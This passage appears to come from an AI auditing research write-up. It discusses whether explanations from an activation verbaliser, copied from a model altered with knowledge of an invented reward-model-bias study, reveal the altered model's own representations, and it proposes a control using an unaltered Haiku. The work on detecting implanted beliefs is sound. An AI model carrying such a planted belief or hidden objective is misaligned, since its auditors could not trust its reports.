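The verbaliser in this experiment began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study. When an explanation mentioned reward-model bias, the idea might have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights. An auditor can use the explanation either way, since both sources come from the altered model, but it shows that the model represented the idea at that token only if the idea came from the activation. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an unaltered Haiku could help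 separate the two sources, because any mention of the study would then have to come from the verbaliser.
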